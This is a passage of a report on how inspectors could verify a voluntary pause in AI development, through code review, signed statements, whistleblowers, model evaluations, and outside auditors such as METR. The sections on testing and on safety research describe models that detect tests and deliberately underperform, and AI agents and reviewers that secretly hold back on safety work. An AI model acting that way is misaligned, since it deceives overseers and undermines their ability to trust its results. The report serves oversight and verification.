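During a pause on large runs, there may be no large run to review, so the check is most useful when the pause ends. If Anthropic had filed a hash of its training code in November, an inspector could compare that code with the version it uses in January and list the changes. The changes wouldn't break Anthropic's promise, because the company openly continued its smaller research, but they would show how much of the lost time that research had made up. If a lab had promised to stop capabilities research altogether,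 an undeclared new method in its first run after the pause would be strong evidence that the research had continued.

A lab could also run the same code on better data. Scher expects improvements in data to be hard to define and detect, and suggests simpler limits that inspectors could check instead. For example, the rules could restrict how much of the data came from AI, which models generated it, or which subjects the data covered.

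### Statements, interviews and whistleblowers

Scher proposes that five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way or planned. The proposal is based on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which makes American chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements. Signed statements are cheap, but Scher thinks they would be "ineffective against a highly competent adversary". A refusal to sign would be more informative than signatures. A sales manager could sign in good faith and know nothing about the research, so the signatories should include whoever allocates the chips and whoever runs pretraining.

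Interviews can reach people who wouldn't volunteer information. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. AI inspectors would need to interview the right people, though. Suppose 30 of a lab's 1,500 technical staff know about a forbidden project. Interviewing 15 staff at random would give inspectors only about a 26% chance of reaching at least one of them, and interviewing 40 would give about a 55% chance. Inspectors would do better to pick people whose jobs the code review had flagged, question them separately about the same job without managers or company lawyers present, and compare their answers with the log.

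Lie detectors are near the bottom of Scher's list of ways to find secret projects. The CIA and the NSA give polygraph tests to all their staff, but scientists haven't established that the tests screen people reliably. Scher thinks even an unreliable result could justify a closer look. But if liars were rare, most people who failed would be honest, for the same reason that most of the code reviewer's flags were false.

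Whistleblowers rank first among these methods. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. If a law fined a lab $1 billion for breaking a pause, an informant could receive at least $100 million under the same terms, more than many employees' shares in the company are worth. A voluntary pause has no fines to fund rewards, so it relies on employees' consciences. IFP wants Congress to pass whistleblower protections, which would at least reduce what informants stand to lose.

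Employees can only report a violation if they know the rules, so Scher would have inspectors explain to researchers what is forbidden and how to report violations. Whistleblowing may become less effective as AI takes over more of the research. A project that once needed 30 people might need three people and a few thousand AI agents, leaving far fewer people who could come forward.

### Testing models for unexplained gains

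If a lab has stopped improving its methods, data and training, its models shouldn't get much better. Outside evaluators could test the lab's best model when the pause begins, then its current models every few weeks. A clear rise in scores would suggest that some of this work had continued. Scher considers this testing most useful where inspectors can see little of the development, but thinks the results can only show that something needs investigating.

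The same model can score higher with better instructions, better tools or more computing time for each answer. To separate these gains from improvements in the model, evaluators could keep a copy of the original model and test both it and the later version with the old and new tools. The scores below are invented.

| | Tools from before the pause | Current tools |
|---|---|---|
| Model from before the pause | 50 | 58 |
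| Current model | 51 | 60 |

The score rose by ten points, but the old model gains eight of those points just from using the new tools. The other two could be noise or a side effect of safety training. If the current model instead scored 58 with the old tools, the lab would have to explain how the model had improved. A gain from new tools might still break the lab's promise, if the pause also covered work on tools.

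Some models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour. A model that deliberately did badly could hide months of progress. Fine-tuning models on the tested skill, as the AI Futures Project suggests, should reveal some of these cases. Testers can also make tests more realistic. Several leading models from 2025 could hardly tell real coding sessions from tests that closely imitated them, though newer models may be better at it. Scher says evaluators still lack techniques that remain reliable as models become more aware of tests.

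A lab can also withhold its best model from evaluators, or save its new methods for the first training run after the pause. Flat evaluation scores are therefore weak evidence that research has stopped.

Tests may also be too imprecise to detect a short pause. METR used about a year of scores on Anthropic's own benchmark index to estimate how much faster the company's models had been improving since October 2025. Its best estimate was that the index had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If a year of internal data leaves that much uncertainty, a six-week pause would be very hard to see in the scores.

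### Disappointing safety research may still be genuine

An inspector might also look at what a lab's safety research has produced. If a lab says it has moved thousands of chips to safety work but has few results after three months, the inspector would naturally suspect that it used the chips for something else.

The AI doing the research may be responsible instead. Suppose a lab gives most of its safety research to AI agents, and the agents secretly underperform. If they finished 30 tasks a week when they could finish 50, the lab would get 40% less safety research from the same chips.

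An honest lab could then look as if it were running a sham. If nobody at the lab had noticed the agents holding back, its managers couldn't explain the poor results.

An inspector could tell sham safety research from agents holding back by reading the agents' transcripts. In a sham, the agents would be working on capabilities. If they were holding back, they would be attempting the safety tasks and giving up too easily. Safety research can also fail because it is difficult. An AI reviewer could hold back in the same way, which is another reason to plant known violations among the jobs it checks.

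### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR has had more access to leading labs than most outsiders. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR's material included five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

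A larger assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR couldn't freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

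This access let METR compare Anthropic's public claims with what it had written privately. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. The private version of the same report was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). That version put the central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

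The difference matters because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Nobody could have discovered this gap from the public report. An inspector checking a pause could similarly compare a lab's announcement with its internal plans.

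But outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid publishing information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know its conclusions and roughly how much is missing. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so seeing it might not have settled the matter.

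On 15 October, Anthropic announced a more permanent arrangement. Six METR staff would work in its offices with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic couldn't veto the publication of their conclusions, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. The team had started work more than a month before Amodei announced the delay to pretraining, so its members may be the outsiders best placed to check the delay. METR's published assessment can't show whether the delay is real, because it covers an earlier period and evaluates how fast Anthropic was advancing, not whether it had stopped anything.

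### The auditors due by 31 December

Other labs will soon have outside auditors too. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord is a voluntary pledge on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December the companies agreed that by the 31st each must hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

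The White House's list commits companies only to hiring an auditor by a published deadline. It doesn't specify whether the auditor may read code and job logs, choose whom to interview or publish findings that the company dislikes. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the hiring deadline by engaging a firm to review its written policies, which would provide almost no evidence of whether it had paused.

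An auditor hired on the last day of December would also arrive too late to observe most of Anthropic's six-week delay and would have to rely on records. METR and Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, had started earlier.

### Who the inspectors answer to

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it isn't independent, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from the job if it were held to the rules for accountants.

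Anthropic requires, among other things, that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). That removes one conflict of interest, but not those created by friendships or the hope of being invited back.

METR's record counters part of this criticism. METR found that one of Anthropic's risk reports failed to support its conclusion, and that the company might already have crossed its own warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have reached either finding. Gyges is more convincing about authority. A lab that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also ask them to leave, and would be most tempted to do so when they had found something. The terms of a pause could make this harder by guaranteeing the evaluators' access until the pause ends and letting them announce at once if the lab restricts it.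 A legal pause could go further by having the government appoint and pay the inspectors, as it does at nuclear plants.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries about the rush to hire auditors because companies' safety claims are too vague to verify and the science of judging those risks is very young. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions and judge the evaluators' work. If evaluators published only verdicts, a company could hire a friendly evaluator and few people would notice.

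This objection is weaker when a lab makes a precise promise. "We will not start a pretraining run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP before 10 January" is either true or false, and an evaluator could publish the answer without revealing how the lab trains its models. A promise to avoid research "aimed at" improving capabilities is much closer to the vague claims that Cotra describes. Readers would learn little from a verdict on that promise without seeing the evidence, which would be the research the lab most wants to protect.

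Every outside inspector is also another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point it had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. Anthropic gives the METR team company equipment and workspace, which should help keep Anthropic's secrets on its premises. But a dishonest lab could use its own equipment to monitor what the inspectors were looking at.

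Monitoring the staff is riskier still. Scher's catalogue includes monitoring software on researchers' work computers and secure rooms where they can't have personal devices. These measures could catch someone who discussed a forbidden experiment by message or ran it from a private laptop. Scher warns that governments could misuse such tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and says that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. It makes sense to start with the computing jobs and the AI agents, which already do much of the research, and to search an employee's messages only when the logs give a reason to.

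Software that records everything employees write could also expose those who talk to inspectors. Since Scher ranks whistleblowers above every other way of finding a secret project, a lab or government that installed such software might lose more information than it gained. Inspectors would need a reporting channel that doesn't pass through the lab's computers, and only the inspectors should hold the records of who used it.
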